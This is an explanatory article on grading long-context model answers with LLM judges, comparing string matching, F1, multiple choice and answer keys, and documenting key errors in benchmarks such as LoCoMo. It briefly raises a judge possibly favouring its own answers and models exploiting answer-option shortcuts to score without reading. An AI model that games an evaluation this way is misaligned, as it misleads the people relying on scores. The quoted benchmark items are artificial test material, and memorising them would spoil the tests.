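# Grading long-context model answers with an LLM judge: strictness, binary scoring and the reliability of automated graders

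## What an LLM judge does when it grades a long-context test

The context window of a large language model (LLM) is the most text it can receive at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some models now accept a million tokens, roughly the length of seven or eight novels. A long-context test measures how well a model uses this much text. The tester gives the model a very long document or conversation and asks questions whose answers have to come from it.

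The simplest design is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides one fact in a long, unrelated text and asks the model to find it. Other tests are closer to office work. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, built its test AA-LCR from 234 documents, including company reports, legal papers and government consultations. Each of the 100 questions comes with about 100,000 tokens of documents, and the model has to combine information from several of them because none states the answer alone. Individual human testers typically got 40% to 60% of the questions right at the first attempt, but largely agreed with the official answers once they saw them. Checking an answer against a good key is much easier than finding it, and automated grading depends on that difference.

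Models answer many long-context tests in their own words, so a program that looks for an exact string would miss correct answers. A person could grade them, but there are too many, because each model answers every question under each test condition. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) put 2,496 questions about long logs of AI agents' actions to 24 models and memory systems. Grading the almost 60,000 answers at thirty seconds each would take about 500 hours, and every added model would increase that time. Testers therefore use a second LLM, the judge, to grade the answers. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which describes an exam benchmark with the same problem, reports that it has become standard to give the judge the correct answer and ask only whether the model's answer is correct.

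### What the judge receives and returns

For each answer, the tester's program fills in a template and sends it to the judge. The template usually has slots for the question, the reference answer (the correct answer from the test's answer key) and the tested model's answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* prints the AA-LCR template in full, and it contains little beyond these slots. The judge must mark an answer correct only if it is consistent with the reference answer, and must reply with a single word, CORRECT or INCORRECT. The program counts each CORRECT as 1 and each INCORRECT as 0, and the test score is the average.

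Suppose the question is why Madame Vidal sold her vineyard, and the reference answer is "to pay her son's gambling debts". One model writes that her son had lost heavily at cards and she had to cover his losses. Any sensible judge accepts this, although it shares hardly a word with the reference answer. Another model writes that she needed money. This is true but leaves out the son and his gambling debts, so the verdict depends on instructions for grading incomplete answers, which the tester may not have written.

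The form of the verdict varies, though a plain binary one is still the most common. *InfoMem* (2026) has its judge write a brief reason before the final 0 or 1, which uses slightly more tokens but lets a person check the reason when a verdict looks odd. *RECON* (2026), a test of agents' memory, sends every free-form answer to two judges from different model families and averages their verdicts, so an answer on which they disagree earns a half. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a single judge, GPT-5, which can itself award a half when an answer contains only some of the required information.

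### The answer key stands in for the text

None of these templates includes the long text. For GDP.pdf, a test with 100 tasks on 4,592 pages of professional documents, Artificial Analysis states that each judge call contains the task, the answer and one criterion (a separately checkable requirement), but not the source PDF.

Giving the judge an answer key instead of the long text saves money, since sending 100,000 tokens along with every answer would make the grading about as expensive as the test. It also avoids circularity. A judge that had to find the evidence in the long text would be doing the same task as the model it grades, with the same weaknesses. With a key, the judge only has to compare two short texts.

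The drawback is that the judge has no information about the text beyond what the key contains. If the novel gives two reasons for the sale of the vineyard and the key records one, a model that finds the other gets a zero. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found the same problem in short-answer grading, where judges that work only from reference answers are limited by the gaps in those answers. Averaging several judges does not help, because they all use the same incomplete key. Removing the key does not solve the problem either, because judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Even carefully made tests can have faulty keys. Artificial Analysis corrected 16 answer keys when it revised AA-LCR, a 100-question test whose makers had tried every question on people.

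### A pipeline from start to finish

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, studied how the position and scatter of facts in a long text affect a model's ability to use them. They used Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories that runs to about two million tokens. A model may remember published facts from its training and answer without reading, so they inserted invented facts about fictional characters and asked about those. To get texts of different lengths, they had segments of the cycle summarised to a target size.

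Each quiz has 30 questions. Some ask for an inserted fact as stated, some ask for a conclusion that follows from the facts, and some test whether the model makes up an answer that isn't in the text. The quizzes tested four models: Gemini-2.5-flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude-4.5-haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2-chat.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili first varied the length of the text and the depth of the facts within it, each in ten steps. They ran every combination under two prompts, a plain one and one that forbids guessing, which makes 200 quizzes per model. The prompt against guessing led some models to decline questions they could have answered. In a second sweep, they kept the text at each model's maximum length and scattered ten facts through it in nine statistical patterns, again under both prompts, for another 18 quizzes. Four models at 218 quizzes each give 872 quizzes and 26,160 answers. GPT-5-mini graded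 all the answers, and a person graded 60 of them as a check.

The judge grades a whole quiz at a time. The prompt describes it as a strict grader and includes a key with 30 correct answers, followed by the tested model's 30 answers in the same order. An answer scores 1 if it is completely correct and matches the key in meaning. It may be worded differently from the key as long as it doesn't add, remove or change any information. Wrong, irrelevant, missing and partly correct answers all score 0. The judge must return exactly 30 lines, each containing only a 1 or a 0.

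Under these rules, the answer "she needed money" scores zero on the question about Madame Vidal. On a literal reading, an answer that gives the gambling debts and adds another true detail from the novel also scores zero, because it adds information. The grader's output contains only digits, so it is impossible to tell whether GPT-5-mini applied the rule that literally.

The template also has no slot for the questions, so unless the key repeats them, the judge compares each pair of answers without seeing the question. This hardly matters for a name or a date, but it matters more when the tested model answers "yes, her brother" and the key's answer is "Lucien", because the judge would need the question to tell whether the two agree.

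Another weakness is that the judge, GPT-5-mini, is one of the four models under test. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call it independent, but it wrote 218 of the 872 answer sheets. This does not prove that it favoured itself. It scored below Gemini and DeepSeek at finding inserted facts, although it could still have given itself some undeserved points. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) deliberately avoids self-grading by using GPT-4o to grade the answers of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, but both models come from OpenAI, and a judge from another developer would be a better choice.

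### One answer per call

Zhao and colleagues use the open model Qwen3-32B as their judge and give it one question, one reference answer and one predicted answer per call. The judge weighs the prediction's factual correctness against the reference, its completeness and its relevance to the question, then replies with only yes or no. Here the judge does have the question, but the prompt lists completeness as a consideration without specifying how incomplete a passing answer may be, so the judge has more discretion than under the Balzac rules.

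Grading in batches of thirty is cheaper because 26,160 verdicts need only 872 calls, and the instructions are sent once per quiz instead of once per answer. But it assumes that the verdict on one answer does not depend on the other answers in the batch. Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested that assumption in *Judged in Company*, using 2,000 items from each of three tasks, one of them short-answer grading. They sorted the same items into different random batches of 25 and counted how many decisions changed. With five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), 11% to 22% of the decisions on short answers and on harmful comments changed. With four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, 6% to 15% changed. Some of this is ordinary instability, since rewording the instruction also changes verdicts, but re-batching changed more of them.

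Batching barely changed how well the judges separated good items from bad, measured against human labels. It may therefore do little harm to an average over thousands of answers but still make a single verdict unreliable. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading each ambiguous item in its own prompt and recovering most of the extra cost by caching the part of the prompt that stays the same.

None of these results come from GPT-5-mini, and the Balzac quizzes keep their questions in a fixed order, so nobody knows how large the effect is on those quizzes. It could be systematic, since Xie and Alanwar traced part of it to the verdicts the judge has already written in the same reply. The same borderline answer could be graded differently depending on whether it follows a weak model's run of zeros or a strong model's run of ones.

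A related kind of batching puts several criteria for one answer into a single call. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), this lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more permissive, increasing both its correct and incorrect acceptances. A larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed less.

### Two ways to be wrong

A binary judge can make two kinds of mistakes. A false acceptance is a wrong answer marked correct, and a false rejection is a correct answer marked wrong. The table shows an invented case in which a judge grades 1,000 answers, 600 of them truly correct. In practice, "truly correct" means that careful human graders judged the answer correct.

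| | Truly correct | Truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks correct | 570 | 40 (false acceptances) | 610 |
| Judge marks wrong | 30 (false rejections) | 360 | 390 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge marks correct, here 570 of 600, or 95%. Specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it marks wrong, here 360 of 400, or 90%. In practice, Zhao and colleagues' judge had similar rates, about 93% for both, on a sample of 300 hand-labelled answers.

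The invented judge made 70 mistakes, but it reports a score of 61% against a true 60% because most of the mistakes happen to cancel. If the same judge grades a weak model with only 200 correct answers in 1,000, it accepts 190 of those and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so it reports 27% when the true score is 20%. For a strong model with 900 correct answers, it reports 86.5% instead of 90%. The judge's error rates are the same in all three cases, but the reported gap between the weak and strong models is 59.5 points instead of 70. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that when a judge is imperfect, the share of answers it marks correct is generally a biased estimate of the true accuracy. A single figure for how often the judge agrees with people, such as the 93% in the table, doesn't show whether the reported score is too high or too low.

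### The decisions a grader has to take

A published score depends on a chain of choices about the judge as well as on the tested model. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-LCR and two other tests a new judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, in August 2026, in a release that also updated a fourth test. Most models moved by less than a point on the company's overall index, but one gained 2.7 points without any change to the model. Someone who sets up such a grading process has to settle the following, in roughly this order:

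1. Whether the test needs a judge at all, or whether string matching or multiple choice would do, and which model should serve as judge.
2. What the answer key contains, including acceptable alternatives, and whether the judge really follows it.
3. How strict the judge should be about answers that omit, add or reword something.
4. Whether a partly correct answer earns nothing or a fraction of a point.
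5. What an abstention earns, meaning an answer such as "I don't know" or "not mentioned in the text".
6. How to test the judge for bias and inconsistency, such as leniency towards its own answers or verdicts that change with the batch.
7. How many answers people should grade as well, so that the judge's sensitivity and specificity can be estimated.
8. How to correct the raw score for the judge's errors, and what to publish beside it.

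## Choosing between string matching, multiple choice and an LLM judge

The cheapest grader is a short program that compares each answer with a reference answer. Exact match accepts an answer only if the two are identical, usually after converting both to lower case and removing punctuation and articles. Substring match accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. Both methods cost almost nothing to run and always give the same answer the same grade.

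String matching suits needle-in-a-haystack tests because the tester invents the needle and can pick something with only one spelling. RULER (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024), a set of synthetic tests, adds decoy needles and needles with several values. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a collection of long-context tests, includes some of RULER's tasks. The model has to find a number or a long random identifier, and the score is the percentage of reference answers that appear in its output. A random identifier can't be paraphrased, so an LLM judge could only add cost and mistakes.

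On ordinary prose, substring matching can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the reference answer is "to pay her son's gambling debts", it rejects the answer that Madame Vidal had to cover her son's losses at cards. It accepts "she said it was to pay her son's gambling debts, but really she wanted to leave the country".

### Token-overlap F1

Token-overlap F1 gives credit for shared words, so an answer can score anywhere between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the answer. F1 combines them:

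F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the answer has A words, the reference has R words and they share S, this simplifies to 2S / (A + R). The reference answer about the vineyard has six words. The table gives the result for a correct paraphrase and for an answer that gets one word wrong.

| Answer | Words | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Her son had lost heavily at cards and she had to cover his losses" (correct) | 14 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
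| "To pay her brother's gambling debts" (wrong) | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The correct answer shares only "her" and "to" with the key. "Son" and "son's" count as different words unless the program reduces words to their stems. The wrong answer scores four times as high because F1 gives "brother's" the same weight as any other word, although the whole answer depends on it.

LoCoMo, a widely used set of questions about very long conversations, originally used F1, which measures word overlap with the answer key. Gadzhiev and Kislov (2026) explain in *Synthius-Mem* why they used an LLM judge instead to test their company's memory system. When asked what pets Melanie has, the system replied that she has a dog named Luna and two cats named Oliver and Bailey. The answer in the key is "Two cats and a dog". With articles removed, the reply contains all four words of the key but is twelve words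 long, so its F1 is 2 × 4 / (12 + 4) = 0.5. The wrong answer "Two cats and a bird" would score higher, at 0.75.

Their second example is less convincing. In the answer key, Melanie got hurt and had to take a break from pottery. The system answered that she was in a serious car accident on a family road trip. Gadzhiev and Kislov count this as correct because they think both describe the same injury. But the system's answer mentions neither an injury nor pottery, and a careful human grader might well reject it. Its F1 score is almost zero, which may be right.

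LLM-judge scores and F1 scores aren't comparable either. Gadzhiev and Kislov report that their system beats people on LoCoMo, 94.4% to 87.9. The system's score is the share of answers that a judge accepted, while the human score is an average F1, which takes points off correct answers that people give in their own words. Criticizing F1 for this is fair, though. In a human check of 100 answers from another memory system, REMem, an LLM judge tracked people's grades better than F1 did.

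For longer answers, testers often used ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words and word sequences. Yen and colleagues compared it with a GPT-4o judge on summaries of long texts. On one of their two sets of summaries, with 128,000 tokens of input, GPT-4o scored 17.0 on ROUGE and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.3. Their judge-based scores were 32.9 and 15.3. When GPT-4o received 128,000 tokens instead of 8,000, its judge-based score more than doubled but its ROUGE score rose by only about a point, so a tester who relied on ROUGE would have concluded that the extra text hardly helped.

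Yen and colleagues didn't use a judge for everything. They kept substring matching for trivia and other factual questions, and a ROUGE score for questions about novels, where most answers are names. The judge used a key to grade summaries and answers to NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts that often need a sentence or more to answer. They chose the grader by the kind of answer each question calls for, which is still a sensible rule.

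### Multiple choice

Multiple choice avoids the problem of paraphrase because the model only has to name a letter. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) chose it for all 503 questions in *LongBench v2*, which cover texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. They considered F1 and ROUGE unreliable, and LLM judges costly and possibly biased. However, the answer key can still be wrong. They checked 70 of the questions themselves and found 68 completely correct, so they estimate an error rate of about 3%.

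A model that guesses among four options gets 25% on average, so its score overstates how many answers it knows. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. The best model that answered directly in 2024 scored 50.1%, which on this assumption means it knew about a third of the answers. The human experts scored 53.7%, but they could reply "I don't know the answer" after 15 minutes, so their score probably includes fewer lucky guesses, which makes the comparison with models less fair.

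Clues in the options are a bigger problem for multiple choice than guessing. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options, it got 41% right, where chance would give 10%. It got 83% on a newer version of TruthfulQA, whose makers had cut the options to two because of an earlier shortcut. Sometimes the right option was longer than the others, or the only one without a unit.

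These tests have short questions, and the effect on LongBench v2 may be different. Bai and colleagues asked for wrong options that would prevent guessing from patterns. But shortcuts do particular damage in a long-context test, because a model can use them to score without reading the text. A model can also use the options to work out what to search for. For example, finding out why Madame Vidal sold her vineyard is harder than checking whether the novel mentions gambling debts. Testers who use multiple choice should therefore also run the questions and options without the text, and publish that score as the baseline instead of 25%.

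### A judge with a key compared with multiple choice

Chandak and colleagues then compared multiple choice with answer matching, their term for grading with a judge that has the reference answer. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest questions in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, because a program can reliably check whether two mathematical expressions are equal. They used the program's verdicts as the standard for assessing each method.

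They report agreement as Scott's π, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two graders agree on a share P of the answers and would agree on a share C by chance, π is (P − C) / (1 − C). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If m is the average of the rates at which the two graders mark answers correct, C = m² + (1 − m)². The invented judge in the previous section agreed with people on 93% of the answers and marked 61% correct, while people marked 60% correct, so C is 0.605² + 0.395² = 0.522 and π is 0.85.

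| Method | Scott's π against the true verdicts |
|---|---|
| Judge with the key, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Judge with the key, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judge without the key, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Tested model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option to which the tested model assigns the highest probability | 0.07 |

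Giving the judge the answer key mattered far more than the judge's size. A tiny model with the key graded better than a model about 400 times its size that had to work out the answer itself. The figure for multiple choice is low because picking the right option is weak evidence that the model would have produced the right answer unaided, not because the program misread the letters. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got the question right only in the multiple-choice version.

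Marking each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from the judge with a key, yet its π was only 0.43. Many of the individual verdicts were wrong, but the errors nearly cancelled out in the average, which can also hide a poor judge's mistakes.

Mathematics has unusually tidy answers, so Chandak and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two of them graded about 800 answers from each test by hand, using the reference answers. Even the small Qwen3-4B agreed with the two graders almost as much as they agreed with each other, and larger judges were within the range of human agreement. Judges without the reference answers were clearly worse, and over 80% of the mistakes made by the strongest of these were wrong answers marked as correct. Moving from multiple choice to free answers also changed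 the ranking of the tested models and lowered their GPQA-Diamond scores by more than 20 points.

This is good evidence that recent models can compare two short answers, though the conditions were favourable. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both graders thought had a single answer and made sense without the options, which removed over a third of the graded questions in each test. The human graders also worked from the answer key, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that the key was right. Nobody tried to fool the judge with vague answers or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, since a model that does well only with an LLM judge deserves suspicion.

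The texts in these tests are short, but the result should carry over fairly well to long-context tests, because a judge with an answer key usually grades without the long text. The answers could differ, though, and a reason or a sequence of events is harder to compare than a number or a technical term.

### The same 31,500 answers under both methods

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RENDER*, directly compare string matching with a judge on a long-context task. They gave nine models the same conversations in different forms, such as the full text, a summary or a list of remembered facts, and asked 500 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory over many chat sessions. Their main grader was a program that marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer as a substring and didn't open with a refusal.

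They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 31,500 of the answers again. The judge received the reference answer and the model's answer but not the question. It had to accept paraphrases, reject answers that lacked a required detail, and mark an answer wrong when in doubt. The table gives the percentage of answers that each grader accepted, averaged over the nine models.

| What the models received | Substring match | Judge | Difference |
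|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, first experiment | 38.5 | 50.5 | 12.0 |
| Last 800 words or so of the conversation | 10.3 | 15.2 | 4.9 |
| Short record with the current fact filled in | 71.4 | 84.5 | 13.1 |
| Full conversation, second experiment | 37.8 | 50.0 | 12.2 |
| List of remembered facts in plain sentences | 46.6 | 57.9 | 11.3 |
| Database-style records | 23.0 | 34.1 | 11.1 |
| Session summaries | 6.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 |

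The two graders agreed on 87% to 88% of the answers. Together with the averages in the table, those rates imply that the judge accepted roughly 3,500 answers that the program rejected, and rejected only about 430 that the program accepted. Changing the string matching to also drop punctuation and articles and accept a match in either direction hardly helped, moving no average by more than three points.

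The answers that the program wrongly accepted are easy to recognise. In one case the key was "1300", and the model wrote that the user was nearing 1300 followers but that it couldn't determine the exact number. In another, the model gave the wrong device as the answer and mentioned the right one later. Si and colleagues tried a stricter check for refusals at the end of an answer, and no average in the table changed by as much as a point.

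The order of the conditions within each experiment stayed the same, so the program was good enough for a broad conclusion. It was less reliable for single models. Under the judge, the advantage of remembered facts over the full conversation shrank from 15.6 points to 6.0 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but grew from 17.0 to 24.0 with Claude Sonnet 4. String matching can also favour one condition over another. Si and colleagues note that on LoCoMo it penalised models that had read the raw conversation, because they tended to give relative dates such as "the week before", which don't match a calendar date.

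The comparison has no human grades, so it doesn't prove that the judge was right in the 3,500 cases. A second judge agreed with the first on 90.7% of a sample of 516 answers, which still leaves room for many errors. But the first judge graded far more leniently than the program despite instructions to be strict, most likely because the program missed paraphrases.

### What tests from 2025 and 2026 use

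Most recent tests with free-form answers use an LLM judge and an answer key. Artificial Analysis (2025) did so with AA-LCR from the start, using the open model Qwen3 235B as the judge. Gadzhiev and Kislov list eight recent memory systems whose developers all used an LLM judge. Si and colleagues, however, still used a substring-matching program as their main grader in 2026.

Multiple choice has also become less common. By November 2026, none of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main index used it. Two of the company's additional tests, one multilingual and one with images, still did. In both, a program extracts the chosen letter.

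In MLCR-AA, one of the company's newer tests, models answer questions about medical records of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens. A panel of three judges compares each answer with an expert's answer and with the record itself. An answer passes only if a majority of the judges find it complete and a majority find no claim that contradicts the record. The panel can catch false statements about things the expert's answer doesn't mention. This is affordable with 60 questions, each asked three times, but it brings back the cost and circularity that grading from a key alone avoids.

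Cost is otherwise a weak argument against a judge. Chandak and colleagues found that grading free-form answers with a judge cost no more overall than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to work through. The cost of a judge matters even less in a long-context test, since usually only the tested model reads the long text.

### When a program is enough

A program is a better grader than an LLM judge when the answer is short, has few enough correct forms for the answer key to list, and comes in a format the tester can enforce. Examples include numbers, dates, identifiers, names from a closed list and yes-or-no answers. Grading is then free, anyone can reproduce the verdicts, and they don't depend on a model that a company may retire.

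Getting the model to follow the required format is often the hard part. If the prompt asks for a date as year, month and day and the model writes "3 May", the program records a reading failure even though the model found the right passage. Yen and colleagues saw models give long answers where a short one was needed, so they added two worked examples to every prompt. The tester can also have the model put its final answer on a marked line, so that the program compares only that line. To check whether rejected answers are actually wrong, the tester can read about fifty of them.

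String matching and an LLM judge also work well together. A program can accept every answer that contains the reference answer and send only the rest to the judge. In the data of Si and colleagues, about a third of the answers contained the reference answer, so this would have saved about a third of the judge calls. It would also have accepted about 430 answers that the judge rejected, raising the average score by about 1.4 points. Accepting only answers identical to the reference answer would save fewer calls, but nearly all of those 430 would still go to the judge.

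Artificial Analysis uses a more cautious version in AA-AnalystAgent, a test with 80 questions about spreadsheets and other business files. The judge grades every answer, but a program also checks whether the number equals the reference value in the right unit and at the requested precision. If it does, the answer passes even if the judge rejected it. The program can't fail an answer, so an unexpected format doesn't count against the model. This saves no money, but it removes the judge's false rejections when a numerical check can confirm the answer.

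When answers are lists of names, an LLM judge and a program can share the grading. In ITBench-AA, where models have to name the components that caused a computer failure, the judge only matches each name in the answer to an entry in the key, and a program calculates the score from the matches. This lets the judge handle variation in wording while keeping the scoring rule in code that anyone can check.

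## Preparing the answer key and checking that the judge follows it

An LLM judge that grades from an answer key repeats the key's mistakes. An entry may be wrong, or it may leave out other correct answers. Even a perfect key only helps if the judge follows it, and some judges rely on what they learned in training instead.

### Wrong entries in the LoCoMo key

LoCoMo, a set of questions about very long conversations, has the best-documented key errors of any long-context test. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) lists 99 wrong entries among 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. In one conversation, a speaker shares a photo of a car and calls it "this beauty", and the caption describes a red sports car. The key's answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", a name that appears only in a search phrase for finding stock photos, which no memory system receives. In another, someone mentions "last Saturday" on a Thursday,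 and the key gives the Sunday. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

If the judge followed this key exactly, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6%. Gadzhiev and Kislov report 94.4% for their memory system. Unless they used a different selection of questions, some of those points must come from answers that repeat the key's mistakes or from verdicts that don't follow the key.

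Penfield Labs works on its own memory product, so it gains commercially if people distrust its rivals' scores. But it published all 99 errors with its scripts, so anyone can check them, and other groups have found similar problems. *LazyMem* (2026), which describes another memory system, reports that three annotators checked the judge's verdicts on 314 LoCoMo questions and went back to the full conversations when an answer-key entry looked suspicious. They found 19 wrong entries (6.1%), with wrong subjects, wrong dates and claims about time that the conversation doesn't support. The margin of error is between two and three points either way, so the two estimates agree well. The *LazyMem* team also kept the faulty questions in its reported scores, so it had little to gain from finding them.

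*Mnemosyne* (2025) reported errors before either of them, but its main example only partly supports its case. One LoCoMo question is what John's degree might be in, and the key gives political science, public administration or public affairs. In the same session, John shows a certificate for a degree in graphic design, so the key looks wrong. But the system answered "Mechanical Engineering", because John had lost a job at a mechanical engineering company. The developers think the judge should have accepted this, though a neutral grader would probably reject both the system's answer and the key's.

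Later papers, including *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) and *DolphinBench* (2026), cite the 6.4% figure without rechecking it. *DolphinBench* also cites user reports of arithmetic errors and mislabelled evidence in LongMemEval, the other common test of conversational memory.

A 6% error rate in the answer key does little harm if it affects all systems equally. If a share e of the entries is wrong and a system with true accuracy a never matches a wrong entry, its expected score is a(1 − e). With e = 0.064, true accuracies of 90% and 80% become 84.2% and 74.9%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.4. The errors matter more when they favour one system. If a system confuses the speakers only in the 24 questions where the key does too, it gains up to 1.6 points over a system that keeps them apart, and developers often advertise smaller leads than that.

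### Finding wrong entries without reading everything

Checking 1,540 entries against long conversations is slow. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab developed a way to decide which questions to check first. They build a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a sound question, models with high total scores should do better than models with low ones. If scores on a question correlate negatively with total scores, something may be wrong with the question. The researchers also use two other statistics to find questions that don't fit with the others.

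An error in a date shows why this works. If the key says Sunday but the text implies Saturday, the strongest models answer Saturday and lose the point, while a weak model that is often a day off may get it.

The researchers tried the method on nine tests and had experts read the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the best case, 84% of these were flawed. They also tried it on GSM8K, a school mathematics test where people had already found 88 flawed questions out of 997. No single statistic found them all, and each found different ones. Correcting the test moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

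Most of the flaws they examined in GSM8K came from the grading program. Among the first 100 questions, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because the program failed to recognise an equivalent answer, such as "$4.00" for "4". Only about one had a wrong key. An LLM judge would probably have avoided most of these errors, so the large change in ranking is weak evidence of how much harm wrong keys do.

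The method can't detect a flawed question that every model fails, because there is no variation to correlate with the total score. This matters for long-context tests. The Ferrari question is probably an example, because no system could know the model of the car. Testers should therefore read every question that all models fail.

The Stanford researchers also had an LLM review each question with its key and several models' answers, and 98% of the GSM8K questions it flagged were invalid. That test was easy for the reviewing model. In a long-context test, the reviewer would also need the passages the answer depends on, or it could only judge whether the answer in the key sounds plausible.

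### Correct answers that the key leaves out

Error rates vary widely between tests, and the error is often an entry that is too narrow. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), which presents a set of Korean speech tests, used LLMs as reviewers and corrected 221 of 4,308 English entries before translating them. The rate was 0.1% for a set of reasoning problems and 13.4% for Web Questions, mainly because the questions in Web Questions allow several answers or have answers that change over time.

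*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* measured how many correct answers such keys miss. The researchers used EVOUNA, a collection of answers by five systems to general knowledge questions, each labelled by comparison with a list of references. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the references. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled wrong were factually correct, while about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. An LLM judge given only the references showed the same imbalance, with 66 false rejections and 5 false acceptances on 624 answers from the development phase.

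The share could be lower in a long-context test, because a novel doesn't change after the tester writes the key. But questions about reasons or character traits have more right answers than trivia questions do. One LoCoMo question asks which personality traits Melanie might say Caroline has, and the key's answer is "Thoughtful, authentic, driven". *Mnemosyne* points out that the conversations also support "inspiring", "strong" and "passionate". Nobody can list every defensible answer to that question, so it would be better to rewrite or drop it.

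Some answers agree with the key but are less precise. In the case of Madame Vidal's vineyard, "to settle a family debt" is less specific than the key's answer but not false. Other answers are more complete than the key. In one case from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, the question asks where a river begins and ends, but the reference gives only the end. The key should state which details an answer must have, because the judge can't work that out from a bare phrase.

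The same paper proposes FactForm, a grader that consults outside evidence when an answer doesn't match a reference:

1. An LLM writes search queries from the question alone, and a program collects passages from Wikipedia. The answer under test plays no part in the search, so a wrong answer can't attract evidence in its own favour.
2. An LLM turns the passages into a short factual note.
3. The judge decides whether the answer commits to one claim and how that claim relates to the references: equivalent, more specific, coarser, partial or different.
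4. If the answer matches a reference or is more specific, it gets full credit. Otherwise the judge checks whether the note supports or contradicts it. If the answer differs from the references and the note is silent, the judge uses its own knowledge.
5. The judge looks for any false statement about the thing asked, which cuts even a matching answer's credit. A program then calculates the score.

Outside evidence helps when the answer key is poor but can increase errors when the key is good. On new answers, FactForm had an average error of 0.077, where 0 is perfect, against 0.112 for the best judge that used only references, mostly because FactForm rejected fewer correct answers. It cost about four times as much, $0.0034 per answer instead of $0.0008. On answers that EVOUNA had already labelled correct, however, the plain binary judge made fewer errors than FactForm, 0.192 against 0.244.

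Wikipedia doesn't cover an invented vineyard, but a tester could search the long text in the same way and give the judge the passages found. Improving the key is usually simpler. The tester reads the rejected answers, checks the promising ones against the text and adds any correct ones to the key. The judge can then recognise the same answer from any later model.

### Judges that ignore the key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a key that contradicts what they learned in training. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA. SciQ covers school science, and the others cover general knowledge. The experiment had four steps:

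1. They replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one. In a random swap, the replacement was the answer to another question of the same type, such as a person for a person. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer.
2. They kept only replacements that conflicted with what the judges themselves held to be true.
3. An LLM wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference, and people checked the results.
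4. Thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families graded every combination of original or swapped key with original or swapped answer.

One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original answer is Gianluigi Buffon, and the random swap is Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The table shows the four pairings for this example, with the percentage of verdicts that two judges got right across all random swaps in NQ-Open.

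| Key | Answer under test | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct | 94.5 | 99.7 |
| Buffon | Joyce John II | Wrong | 98.5 | 97.1 |
| Joyce John II | Buffon | Wrong | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct | 26.8 | 98.7 |

The accuracy gap is the average of the first two rows minus the average of the last two. It is 37.3 points for GPT-4o and 2.8 for GPT-5. GPT-4o rejected nearly three quarters of the answers that matched the swapped key, although grading them only required checking that two names were the same.

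The results on SciQ were worse. GPT-4o fell from 98.5% with the original keys to 49.8% with random swaps, while GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. The next table breaks down the SciQ results for some of the judges. A judge that followed the swapped key perfectly would have 100 in the fourth column and 0 in the fifth.

| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | Accepts answers that match the swapped key | Accepts true answers that contradict the swapped key |
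|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
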